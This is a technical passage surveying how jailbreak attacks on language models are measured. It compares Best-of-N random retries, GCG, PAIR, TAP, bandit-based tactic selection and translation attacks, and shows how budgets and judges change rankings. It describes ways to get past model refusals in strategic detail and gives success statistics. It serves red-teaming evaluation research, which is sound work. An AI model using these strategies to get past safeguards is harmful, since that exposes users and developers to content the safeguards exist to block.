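1. For each training goal, a beam search like BEAST's writes a suffix, except that the generator proposes the next tokens, 48 for each of four survivors. The search draws the new survivors at random, favouring low losses.
2. Fine-tuning makes the generator more likely to write the suffixes that the beam search found.

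A better generator proposes better tokens for the next beam search. Paulus and colleagues found that beam search produced much better suffixes than greedy search, so keeping several candidates is still useful here, but only during training.

One beam search for a suffix of up to 30 tokens scores up to 5,616 candidates (48 + 29 × 192). Ten passes over 312 training goals score up to about 17.5 million candidates, roughly the same number as 68 full GCG runs. Training against a target with 7 billion parameters took about 16 hours on two A100 processors. The trained generator writes a suffix in one or two seconds, whereas the older methods in the comparison took at least 20 minutes.

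The full cost of attacking one goal is therefore

training cost / number of goals + cost of writing and sending the suffix

One attempt is a fair measure if the training evaluations are spread over a great many goals, or if only calls to the target model are scarce and the training used a proxy. Neither was true of the main experiments. The training measured losses on the target itself, and there were only 104 test goals, so each goal's share of the training was up to 168,000 evaluations, about two-thirds of a GCG run.

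These are the success rates on the test goals. The GCG suffix is a single one optimised for all the training goals together.

| Target model | AdvPrompter, 1 attempt | AdvPrompter, 10 attempts | GCG, 1 attempt | GCG, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 33.4% | 87.5% | 36.7% | 82.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.3% | 96.1% | 46.2% | 99.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 7.7% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

With one attempt the generator is no clear improvement on a shared suffix. Its advantage is that nine more suffixes cost almost nothing, while nine more from GCG take nine more searches. On Llama 2 it reached 12.5% and 46.1% after a head start on suffixes found against Vicuna 13B, which is further work that the attempt count leaves out. (The judge only looked for refusal phrases. A stricter one lowered the rates by 10% to 15%.)

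The ten suffixes don't depend on one another's results, so the ten-attempt rates already measure random retrying. They are lower than the rates given by the repeated-attempt formula, which would turn a single-attempt rate of 33.4% on Vicuna into 98% after ten attempts.

### Best-of-N sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) took random retrying much further. The method makes small random changes to the letters of a request, sends the result, and has a judge rate the reply. It repeats this, starting afresh each time, until an attempt succeeds or it reaches the limit of N attempts.

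They tested it on 159 requests with up to 10,000 attempts each, and manually checked every reply the judge flagged. The method succeeded on 89% of requests against GPT-4o, 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% against Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024. Sending a request once, unaltered, succeeded 0.6% of the time on Sonnet and never on Gemini.

The success rate rose quickly at first and then more slowly. On Sonnet, it was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. If every request had been equally difficult, it would have reached 99.5% after 1,000.

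Hughes and colleagues instead fitted the power law from the first section, in which the negative logarithm of the success rate is a × N^(−b). The two Sonnet figures give b ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides this logarithm by about 1.9. The curve passes through 62% at 1,000 attempts and would reach 88% at 100,000. Prediction is a better test of the power law, because any two points fit some power law. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but their predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

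Remembering which changes worked may not have helped, because Hughes and colleagues found no significant relationship between the changes and the content of the requests. The target models also couldn't distinguish successful variants from failed ones. Successful variants worked 46% of the time on Sonnet, 24% on GPT-4o and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro when the researchers sent them again. The researchers conclude that the method exploits randomness and doesn't discover reliable patterns.

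For a hard request, some variants may be much more likely to succeed than others. Suppose a request took 1,000 attempts, which suggests a chance of roughly 0.1% per attempt. If the successful variant then worked on even 15% of repeat attempts, it was far better than a typical one. The published averages mix easy and hard requests, so they don't show whether this happens. Even if it does, a search may be unable to use it, because a yes-or-no judge identifies a good variant only after the attack has succeeded.

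An attack can also combine a one-shot change with random retries. On Sonnet, a prefix prepared in advance cut the attempts needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274, not counting the work of preparing the prefix. The prefix alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests.

### Why unequal goals break the formula

Some requests are harder than others on nearly every model. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took, the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations between 0.6 and 0.8. *Escaping Alignment* builds a model of random retries on such differences. For one goal and one variant of the request, the chance that a response succeeds is

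p = e^(−α − η/T)

with an upper limit of 1. Here α is a barrier that belongs to the goal, η is an extra barrier that depends on the variant, and T is the sampling temperature. The name "trap model" comes from physics, where similar equations describe a particle escaping over barriers of random height.

Averaging p over the variants of one goal gives a single number, e^(−E), where E is the goal's overall difficulty. As the first section explained, the repeated-attempt formula holds for one goal but not for an average over unequal ones. In this model, E varies between goals roughly along a bell curve. For Qwen2.5 7B the fitted curve has a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76, which gives these chances of success:

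| Goal | Per attempt | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation easier | 7.1% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Average difficulty | 1.2% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| One harder | 0.21% | 19% | 88% | 100% |
| Two harder | 0.04% | 4% | 30% | 97% |

The easy goals raise the average chance of success per attempt to about 5%. Putting 5% into the formula predicts success on over 99% of goals after 100 attempts, but calculating each goal's chance separately and then averaging gives about 63%. For Qwen2.5 3B, the standard deviation is only 0.55, so its goals differ much less in difficulty and the formula overestimates success by less.

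The bell curve also explains why no fixed power law fits. After N attempts, most of the remaining goals have an E above ln N, and ten times as many attempts raise that cutoff by 2.3. Under a power law, each tenfold increase would remove the same fraction of the remaining goals. Under a bell curve, each increase removes a larger fraction than the last because the tail thins out faster and faster. In the measurements, the exponent for the failure rate rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred. A rising exponent would also make forecasts of success from early attempts too low, the error Hughes and colleagues saw on the weaker models.

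Eventually only the hardest goal in a test set remains, and the failure rate then falls exponentially, as it does for any single goal. *Escaping Alignment* argues that an exponential phase reported in other work arose this way, from the limited number of test goals rather than a change in the target model's behavior.

When fitted to at most 100 variants per goal, the model predicted failure rates at up to 10,000 variants with a typical error of about 23% (0.09 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). The best rival formula was off by 0.22 and 0.29 on the same scale for the two models tested. However, the evidence comes only from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the variants were made by adding noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which an outside user can't do. People also agreed with only 14% of the successes that the main judge flagged. Stricter judges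 changed the fitted difficulties but not the quality of the predictions, so the shape of the curve is more trustworthy than the rates.

### New variants or more responses

Best-of-N draws one response to each variant. An attacker could instead draw several responses to the same variant. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that for one goal half of all variants succeed 20% of the time and the other half never succeed. Drawing one response to each of ten random variants gives at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%. Drawing ten responses to one random variant lowers that probability to ½ × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 45%, because half the time the chosen variant never succeeds.

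This holds in general. If the only cost is the number of responses, new variants are always at least as good, and they are better whenever variants differ. But a model must read a new variant before it can respond, and it can keep the result of that reading for further responses. Let r be the cost of reading one variant, measured in responses. An attack with N variants and M responses to each then costs

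N × (r + M)

*Escaping Alignment* works out the best M for Qwen2.5 3B, using its fitted spread of variants:

| Cost of reading, r | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best number of responses per variant, M | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 9.1 |

When r is below about 0.05, one response per variant is best. At r = 1, the same equations imply that sampling four responses per variant reaches any given chance of success for about 27% less than sampling one. A short question with a long reply has a small r, which favours new variants, while a long document followed by a one-word answer has a large r, which favours repeated responses. One response per variant (M = 1) is still best for an attacker who pays for the full prompt at every call or whose query budget counts calls.

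The same reasoning applies when new variants take a lot of compute to produce, not just to read. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) compared the compute needed for one more step of an iterative attack with that needed for one more 256-token response. A step of PAIR took as much compute as 35 responses, a step of BEAST as much as 45, and a step of GCG as much as 92. An attack that optimises for hundreds of steps and then draws a single response therefore uses its compute inefficiently.

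### Whether refinement improved the prompt

Beyer and colleagues also tested directly whether feedback had improved the candidates. For each step of an attack, they sampled 50 responses to that step's prompt and compared its success rate with that of the attack's first prompt. Of five attacks, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved. AutoDAN had little room to improve because its handwritten starting prompts already worked well on two of the four target models.

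Running GCG for 250 steps instead of 5 raised success within 50 responses from 46% to 79% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 4% to 52% on a version of Llama 2 trained to resist this type of attack. On a model with another defence, Circuit Breakers, success rose only from 7% to 11%. GCG's feedback therefore helped when the number of responses was equal, but the extra 245 steps used as much compute as generating about 22,500 responses.

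*LIAR* (2024) similarly attributes most of PAIR's success in a test against GPT-3.5 to sampling many opening prompts, before any refinement. Chao and colleagues had noticed the same tendency when they chose to run many short chains.

### Learning which ingredients work

Random changes to letters offered nothing to learn from. Ingredients with a meaning may offer more. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, started from a public library of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 tactics for phrasing them. An existing method, WildTeaming, picks a request and a tactic at random and has an attacker model turn them into a prompt. The researchers, who work at the bank Capital One, replaced the random choice with a learned one:

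1. Draw 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic.
2. Have a small neural network estimate each combination's chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is.
3. Draw a random score for each combination from a bell curve with that mean and spread, and pick the highest.
4. Write and send the prompt, and have a judge rate the response as a success or a failure.
5. Update the network. If the combination succeeded, block it from being used again.

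Step 3 is called Thompson sampling. If one combination has an estimate of 0.30 with a spread of 0.02, and another has 0.20 with a spread of 0.15, the second still beats the first about a quarter of the time, which lets the search test whether the second's estimate was too low. Because of step 5, no successful combination is kept, so the search's only memory is the network's 2,201 weights.

Zymet and colleagues gave random and learned selection 10,000 trials each, with the same attacker model and judge. The learning took place during those trials, so they include its cost. A "cautious" setting explored more and an "aggressive" one relied more on past successes. The table gives successful trials, with the number of different requests among them in brackets:

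| Target model | Random | Learned, cautious | Learned, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
| Llama 3 70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

This is the clearest evidence here that feedback helps at an equal number of trials. How much it helps depends on whether the tester wants more successes or wants to cover more requests. On Llama 3 70B, the aggressive setting had five times as many successes as random selection but covered only 22% more requests. The cautious setting had fewer successes than the aggressive one but covered 53% more requests than random selection. When each prompt combined three tactics instead of one, the aggressive setting also covered over 50% more requests than random selection on the two models tested.

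The network chooses the request as well as the tactic, so it can also succeed by picking easy requests. This seems to explain much of the aggressive setting's success, since its requests became more alike during the search while its tactics stayed varied. These figures don't measure attack success on a fixed set of goals, so they can't be compared with TAP's or GCG's.

A second experiment fixed the goals, so the network could choose only the tactic. After 10,000 training trials, it had up to 150 attempts at each of 400 new goals. It succeeded on 93.4% of them against Llama 3 70B, compared with 67.2% for the best earlier method and 24.4% for TAP, both taken from an earlier paper. Training adds only 25 trials per goal when spread over all 400, but a larger problem is that random selection wasn't also tested with 150 attempts per goal. It succeeded in 8.8% of trials on this model in the first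 experiment, and at that rate 150 independent attempts would almost always include a success. Differences in difficulty between goals would lower random selection's success rate across goals by an unknown amount.

### What the learner knew beforehand

A library of this size contains about 670 million pairs of a request and a tactic, so 10,000 trials can test almost none of them. The network can generalize from these trials because it receives each text as ten numbers derived from an embedding model, which was pretrained contrastively to place texts with similar meanings close together. One success therefore raises the estimates for many similar pairs.

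When Zymet and colleagues used embeddings from BERT, which lacks that pretraining, the network learned more slowly and ended with a lower success rate. So the claim that it learns within 10,000 trials depends on what the embedding model had already learned from other data. Reusing a public embedding model is reasonable and requires no calls to the target, but the same learning rule could do much worse on ingredients that the embedding model represents badly. The 10,000 trials also exclude the runs against Mistral 7B that the researchers used to choose the network's settings.

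The learned preferences partly carried over to other targets. An aggressive network trained on Mistral 7B succeeded in 25.4% of trials on Llama 3 70B without further training. Random selection succeeded in 8.8%, and a network trained on Llama 3 70B itself succeeded in 45.0%.

### How much exploration costs

Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, study a simpler choice: which of 70 known rewrites to use on a given target model. Testing every rewrite on each of their 9,036 training requests would take about 630,000 calls. A bandit algorithm takes only 9,036, because it tries one rewrite per request and shifts towards those that succeed. Its average shortfall against the single best rewrite, called regret, provably approaches zero as the number of requests grows.

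The guarantee is weaker than it sounds at this scale. For EXP3, one of the algorithms they use, a standard bound on the average regret is

√(2 n ln n / T)

With n = 70 and T = 9,036, the bound is 0.26, so the theory allows a success rate up to 26 percentage points below that of the best rewrite. Halving the bound requires four times as many requests. Actual results can be much better than the bound.

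The comparison with 630,000 calls also overstates the bandit's advantage, because an attacker could use the same 9,000 calls to test all 70 rewrites on 129 requests. Shukla and colleagues object that an unlucky order of requests could mislead this method. For Llama 3.1 70B, they constructed an order that led it to pick a rewrite that later succeeded only 5.1% of the time, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2%. This is a weakness if someone else controls the order, but an attacker who owns the list can shuffle it. A success rate estimated from 129 random requests has a standard error of at most 4.4 points, which is accurate enough to avoid choosing a rewrite that much worse than the best.

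After the exploration phase, the bandit algorithms clearly beat choosing rewrites at random when each test request got one attempt. Averaged over 15 open models, Thompson sampling gained 37 percentage points and EXP3 gained 27. Without the exploration phase, the algorithms had to learn on the 1,239 test requests themselves, about 18 per rewrite, and did much worse.

The learner used 9,036 calls for exploration and 1,239 for testing, enough in total to give random choice about eight attempts at each test request. The reported gains imply that random choice succeeded roughly 47% of the time with one attempt. Eight independent attempts at that rate would succeed on 99% of requests, more than the learner managed with one. The rate would be lower, perhaps by a lot, if some requests are harder than others, and Shukla and colleagues didn't run the comparison. Learning is more useful to an attacker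 who has many more goals than there were test requests, can make only one or two attempts at each, or can explore on a proxy model. In their tests, EXP3 weights learned on Gemma 3 12B did almost as well on the 27B version as weights learned on the 27B version itself.

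## When a change of budget or judge reverses the ranking

The ranking of two attacks can reverse when the budget changes. Nguyen and colleagues found an example in October 2026, when they ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B with the same 50 goals. Each attack had its own budget, ranging from one to 25 responses per goal, and they rated the results with three judging procedures.

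### A reversal on Vicuna

DeepInception is a one-shot method that sets every request inside the same fictional story. The study's rewriting attack is iterative and has the target model rephrase a request over several rounds. Nguyen and colleagues ran both on Vicuna with two sets of limits:

| Attack | Original limits | Success | Revised limits | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 1 response | 32% | 5 responses | 66% |
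| Rewriting | 5 searches of up to 5 rounds | 64% | 1 search of up to 5 rounds | 16% |

Rewriting went from 32 points ahead (16 of 50 goals) to 50 points behind (25 of 50). Each figure comes from a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

The revised limits cut rewriting's responses from 25 to five and its separate searches from five to one, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the budget or show that rewriting had won only because it had more responses. Nguyen and colleagues did not test five searches of one round each, which would also have used five responses while keeping all five starting points. Nor did they test a single search of 25 rounds, which would have kept the original budget with only one starting point.

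The repeated-attempt formula gives a rough estimate of how much the extra searches raised the success rate. If one search succeeds 16% of the time on every goal, at least one of five independent searches succeeds 1 − 0.84⁵ = 58% of the time, close to the original 64%. The number of searches could therefore account for most of the drop, though the 16% rests on only eight successes. For DeepInception, which succeeds 32% of the time with one response, the formula gives 85% for five. The measured rate of 66% is lower, as expected if some goals are harder than others.

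Even the revised limits don't equalise calls to the target model. The rewriting attack makes extra calls to rephrase requests and check for refusals, but it still lost.

### Changing only the budget

He, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Fair ASR*, giving the searches and samplers among their 11 attacks up to 100 calls to the target model per goal and recording how success grew with each call. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led within five calls, succeeding on 60.5% of 200 goals, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, which retries random variants. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N had overtaken it, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%.

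The gap at 100 calls is only nine goals, and which method leads depends on the target model. TAP led 85.0% to 54.5% on GPT-4o, but Best-of-N led by wide margins on both GPT-OSS models. TAP also used a small attacker model, Qwen2.5 7B, and might do better with a stronger one.

Eight fixed templates from an older attack, CodeAttack, averaged 90.7% success across the five target models in at most eight calls, while TAP averaged 70.3% with up to 100. The call count leaves out the work people had already done to design the templates. It also understates the computation used by ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites requests with a language model. ReNeLLM averaged 98.7% success with 3.9 target calls, but it can call its attacker model many times before it sends anything to the target. He et al. therefore report attacker calls separately, and no attack that used an attacker model was best on both counts.

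### Three judges, three orders

Nguyen and colleagues' first judging procedure, keyword matching, counts any response that contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second is a classifier that scores how risky a response looks. The third is a model judge, Qwen3 30B, which follows a published scoring guide called StrongREJECT. Under that guide a refusal scores 0 and any other response scores

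(s + c − 2) / 8

where s and c rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the response is. A score above 0.5 counts as success.

These are the success rates over all three target models. "Final responses" is the number of responses per goal that the procedure could choose from.

| Attack | Type | Final responses | Keywords | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | sampled | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
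| PAIR | iterative | 3 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | iterative | 5 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | one-shot | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | iterative | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | iterative | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | sampled | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | one-shot | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

A tester who relied on keyword matching would recommend translation, PAIR or rewriting. With the model judge, translation drops from first to last, and the best of five persuasive rewordings beats every iterative attack. Even DeepInception's single response slightly beats the strongest of them.

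Translation did well on keyword scoring because a response can avoid refusing without answering the question. For example, a model asked in Zulu how a knight moves in chess might reply with the same question in English. Of the 50 Vicuna responses that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, 31 repeated the question in English this way.

The classifier counted no successes for DeepInception but far more for translation than the model judge did, so it isn't simply stricter. Some of the disagreement may arise because the model judge scored every response and kept the highest score, while the classifier received only the response that a separate scoring model chose. Nguyen and colleagues didn't validate the model judge against human labels. The judge, Qwen3 30B, also wrote the persuasive rewordings, which could have helped them, although it also guided PAIR, which did poorly.

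### Asking the same question 100 times

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B 100 times. With one response per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three procedures. With 100 responses, it was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the model judge. An informal reading by hand put it at about 42%. Some of the responses that passed the keyword test were incoherent.

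In the main benchmark, none of the eight attacks on Llama 2 had a success rate above 30% with the model judge. Plain repetition therefore beat all of them, although it had 100 responses and they had at most 25. None of the eight has been shown to improve on repetition with the same budget, though this doesn't make repetition a better attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues found something similar on a different set of 160 requests. Repeating each request 50 times at a high sampling temperature succeeded on 83% of them, compared with a published 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Many of the requests were also fairly innocent, and Llama 2 had answered 31% of them at the first attempt in the original study.

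### How selection magnifies a judge's mistakes

A judge can distort a ranking even when every attack submits one response. Let a be the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f its false-positive rate, the share of failures that it passes. Then

measured success = h × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two target models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge errs in different directions on the two models, so the formula gives a measured rate of 60% for one (h = 0.90, f = 0.30) and 46% for the other (h = 0.76, f = 0.16). The same can happen with two attacks on one model if one of them tends to produce responses that the judge misclassifies.

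Repeated attempts make false positives much more damaging. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 2% of failed responses (an invented figure), and an attack produces 50 responses to one goal, all of them failures. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If a judge wrongly marks 2% of failed responses as successful, and its errors are independent, it has a 40% chance of making at least one such error across 25 failed responses. The same judge therefore favours whichever attack has the larger budget, and a tester who validated it only on single responses would not notice.

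Retesting the winner with a fresh judge helps because the search selected that response for passing the first judge, not the second. If the second judge also has a 2% false-positive rate and its errors are unrelated to the first judge's, only 0.64 × 0.02 = 1.3% of hopeless goals still count as successes. But a search may stop at a false success when a later attempt would have worked. Continuing until a response passes both judges avoids this, and the chance of a false success within 50 responses is still about 2%.

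The retest is less effective when the second judge shares the first judge's errors. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's mistakes, about 32% of hopeless goals pass, and if it repeats all of them, the retest has no effect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that shared errors are common. People labelled more than 6,000 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful, and four other judges then rated them. On a set with equal numbers of real and false successes, the other judges did little better than chance. One was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on responses that the rest had all got wrong.

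Those accuracies look worse than judges' usual ones, partly because the set excludes responses that the first judge recognised as refusals. They are the relevant figures for a retest, which also covers only responses that a first judge has passed.

In the same study, correcting for false positives moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest on Gemma 3 1B. Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged reply by hand in their tests of Best-of-N, so their figures don't have this problem. The study by He and colleagues relied on a single automatic judge, Llama Guard 4. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of replies, an attack will appear to succeed within 100 calls on 63% of the goals it can't achieve, so I'm somewhat suspicious of Best-of-N's late lead over TAP.

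*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first. This works if the judge's mistakes are independent across responses, but if something about the goal confuses the judge, it may have flagged all of them wrongly.

### A success rate with a penalty for steps

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tried to put success and cost into one number. (Both also worked on the Nguyen study.) Each goal gets the score

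Z = max(0, S − c × (K / N)²)

S is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. K is the number of steps after the first, N is the most that the attack may take, and c sets the size of the penalty. Menon and Cheng use c = 0.2, so a success is worth between 0.8 and 1, and they average the scores over all goals. They tested GCG with 250 steps, PAIR with 20, and a single persuasive rewording:

| Target model | GCG | GCG, penalised | PAIR | PAIR, penalised | One rewording |
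|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54.0% | 45.3% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% | 39.0% | 31.0% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 53.0% | 45.1% | 60.0% | 48.0% | 60.8% |

The penalty moves PAIR from ahead of the rewording to behind it on Vicuna and Mistral. On Mistral, this reversal depends on the choice of c, since PAIR would still have led with c = 0.19.

PAIR lost exactly 20% of its score on every model. This is the largest possible penalty, so every success must have counted as if it came at the last step. Menon and Cheng say that PAIR used all 20 iterations, although they define an attack as ending at its first success. If PAIR had stopped after a success at its third query, the penalty for that goal would have been about 0.002.

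Menon and Cheng treat GCG more leniently, counting only its steps up to the one with the lowest loss, even though that step can't be identified until all 250 have run. If they had counted all 250, GCG would have scored 43.2%, 36.8% and 42.4%.

The larger problem is dividing by N. Nineteen extra steps incur the full 0.2 penalty if the limit is 19, but only about 0.001 if the limit is 249, so raising an attack's limit can lower its penalty. Dividing by N also gives 250 steps of GCG and 20 of PAIR the same maximum penalty, although the full GCG run takes about 33 times as much compute by Beyer and colleagues' per-step estimates. Menon and Cheng used probe sampling, which would reduce that ratio, but probably not to near one.

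The stated reason for penalizing calls is detection rather than compute, since each call gives a deployed system another chance to detect the attack. That makes sense for PAIR. But GCG needs the target model's weights, so an attacker can run it on a private copy and send the deployed system only the finished suffix. The penalty therefore doesn't measure GCG's risk of detection, and it doesn't measure compute either.

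*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures an attack's budget in operations rather than steps, which can change the ranking. On Qwen3 4B, PAIR succeeded on 98% of goals within ten steps, compared with 86% for a set of simple templates. But to reach 50% success, the templates needed 21 trillion operations per goal and PAIR needed 31 trillion. PAIR is therefore the better choice when steps are limited and high coverage matters, while the templates are better when compute is limited and 50% success is enough.

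### Published settings or equal budgets

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn papers into working code for 30 attacks, then ran them all on ten models with one judge. Each attack kept its published settings, which is the right design for testing whether a method still works as its inventors described it. Forcing PAIR into a five-call budget would not answer that question. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't equalise budgets, and they plot success against tokens to compensate. PAIR did well but used far more tokens per query than some attacks with competitive success rates.

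Published settings are less suitable for comparing kinds of search. Averaged over all ten models, attacks that use the target model's feedback had the highest success rate, 60.3%. Their success rate was 71.5% on GPT-4, compared with 45.0% for random sampling, but only 26.8% on GPT-5.1, compared with 50.9% for random sampling. Fang and colleagues suggest that feedback helps less when a model's refusals reveal little.

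That may be true, but the sampling group has only five members, and the two that scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1 are variants of one method. The other three must average about 23.5%, slightly below the feedback group. So the reversal on GPT-5.1 may be due to one effective way of wording requests rather than to sampling.

The reproductions also add noise. Their success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average, in both directions, so small gaps between attacks mean little.

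### What a fair comparison has to report

Testers should report success at several budgets, because results at a single budget can't show where the ranking of two attacks reverses. They should also plot the success rate of unchanged requests, repeated under the same limits, on the same chart. Attacks that normally submit one response should be allowed to submit more. According to Beyer and colleagues, a standard GCG run uses less than 0.01% of its compute on its one final response. Drawing 50 responses would therefore add less than 0.5%.

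Papers should also report their choice of settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) found that PAIR's best configuration misses some goals that its other configurations reach. A defender who sees only the best result may leave a model open to attacks that pursue those goals.

Testers should count the resources listed in the first section separately, and include any training or template design done beforehand. Someone attacking a monitored service may care only about the number of calls to the target, while someone with a private copy of the model cares about compute. Money is also a useful measure. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would spend, in dollars, to find a jailbreak that works on many requests, including the cost of confirming that it is reliable.

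A report should also state what ended each search. If a judge's verdict ended it, a different judge can't fairly rescore the results, because under that judge the search might have continued and found something better. Saving every candidate and response, including the failures, at least lets others see where each search stopped and why.

Finally, the judge needs validation on the responses each attack produces, including the effects of selection. To keep false successes below 5% of the goals an attack cannot achieve, with 50 responses per goal, the judge's false-positive rate must be no higher than about 0.1%. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes roughly 3,000 labelled failures, all judged correctly. For a test with 200 goals, it takes much less work to have people read the winning responses, of which there are at most 200. This catches false successes but not real ones that the judge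 missed, so people also need to read a random sample of the responses it rejected.
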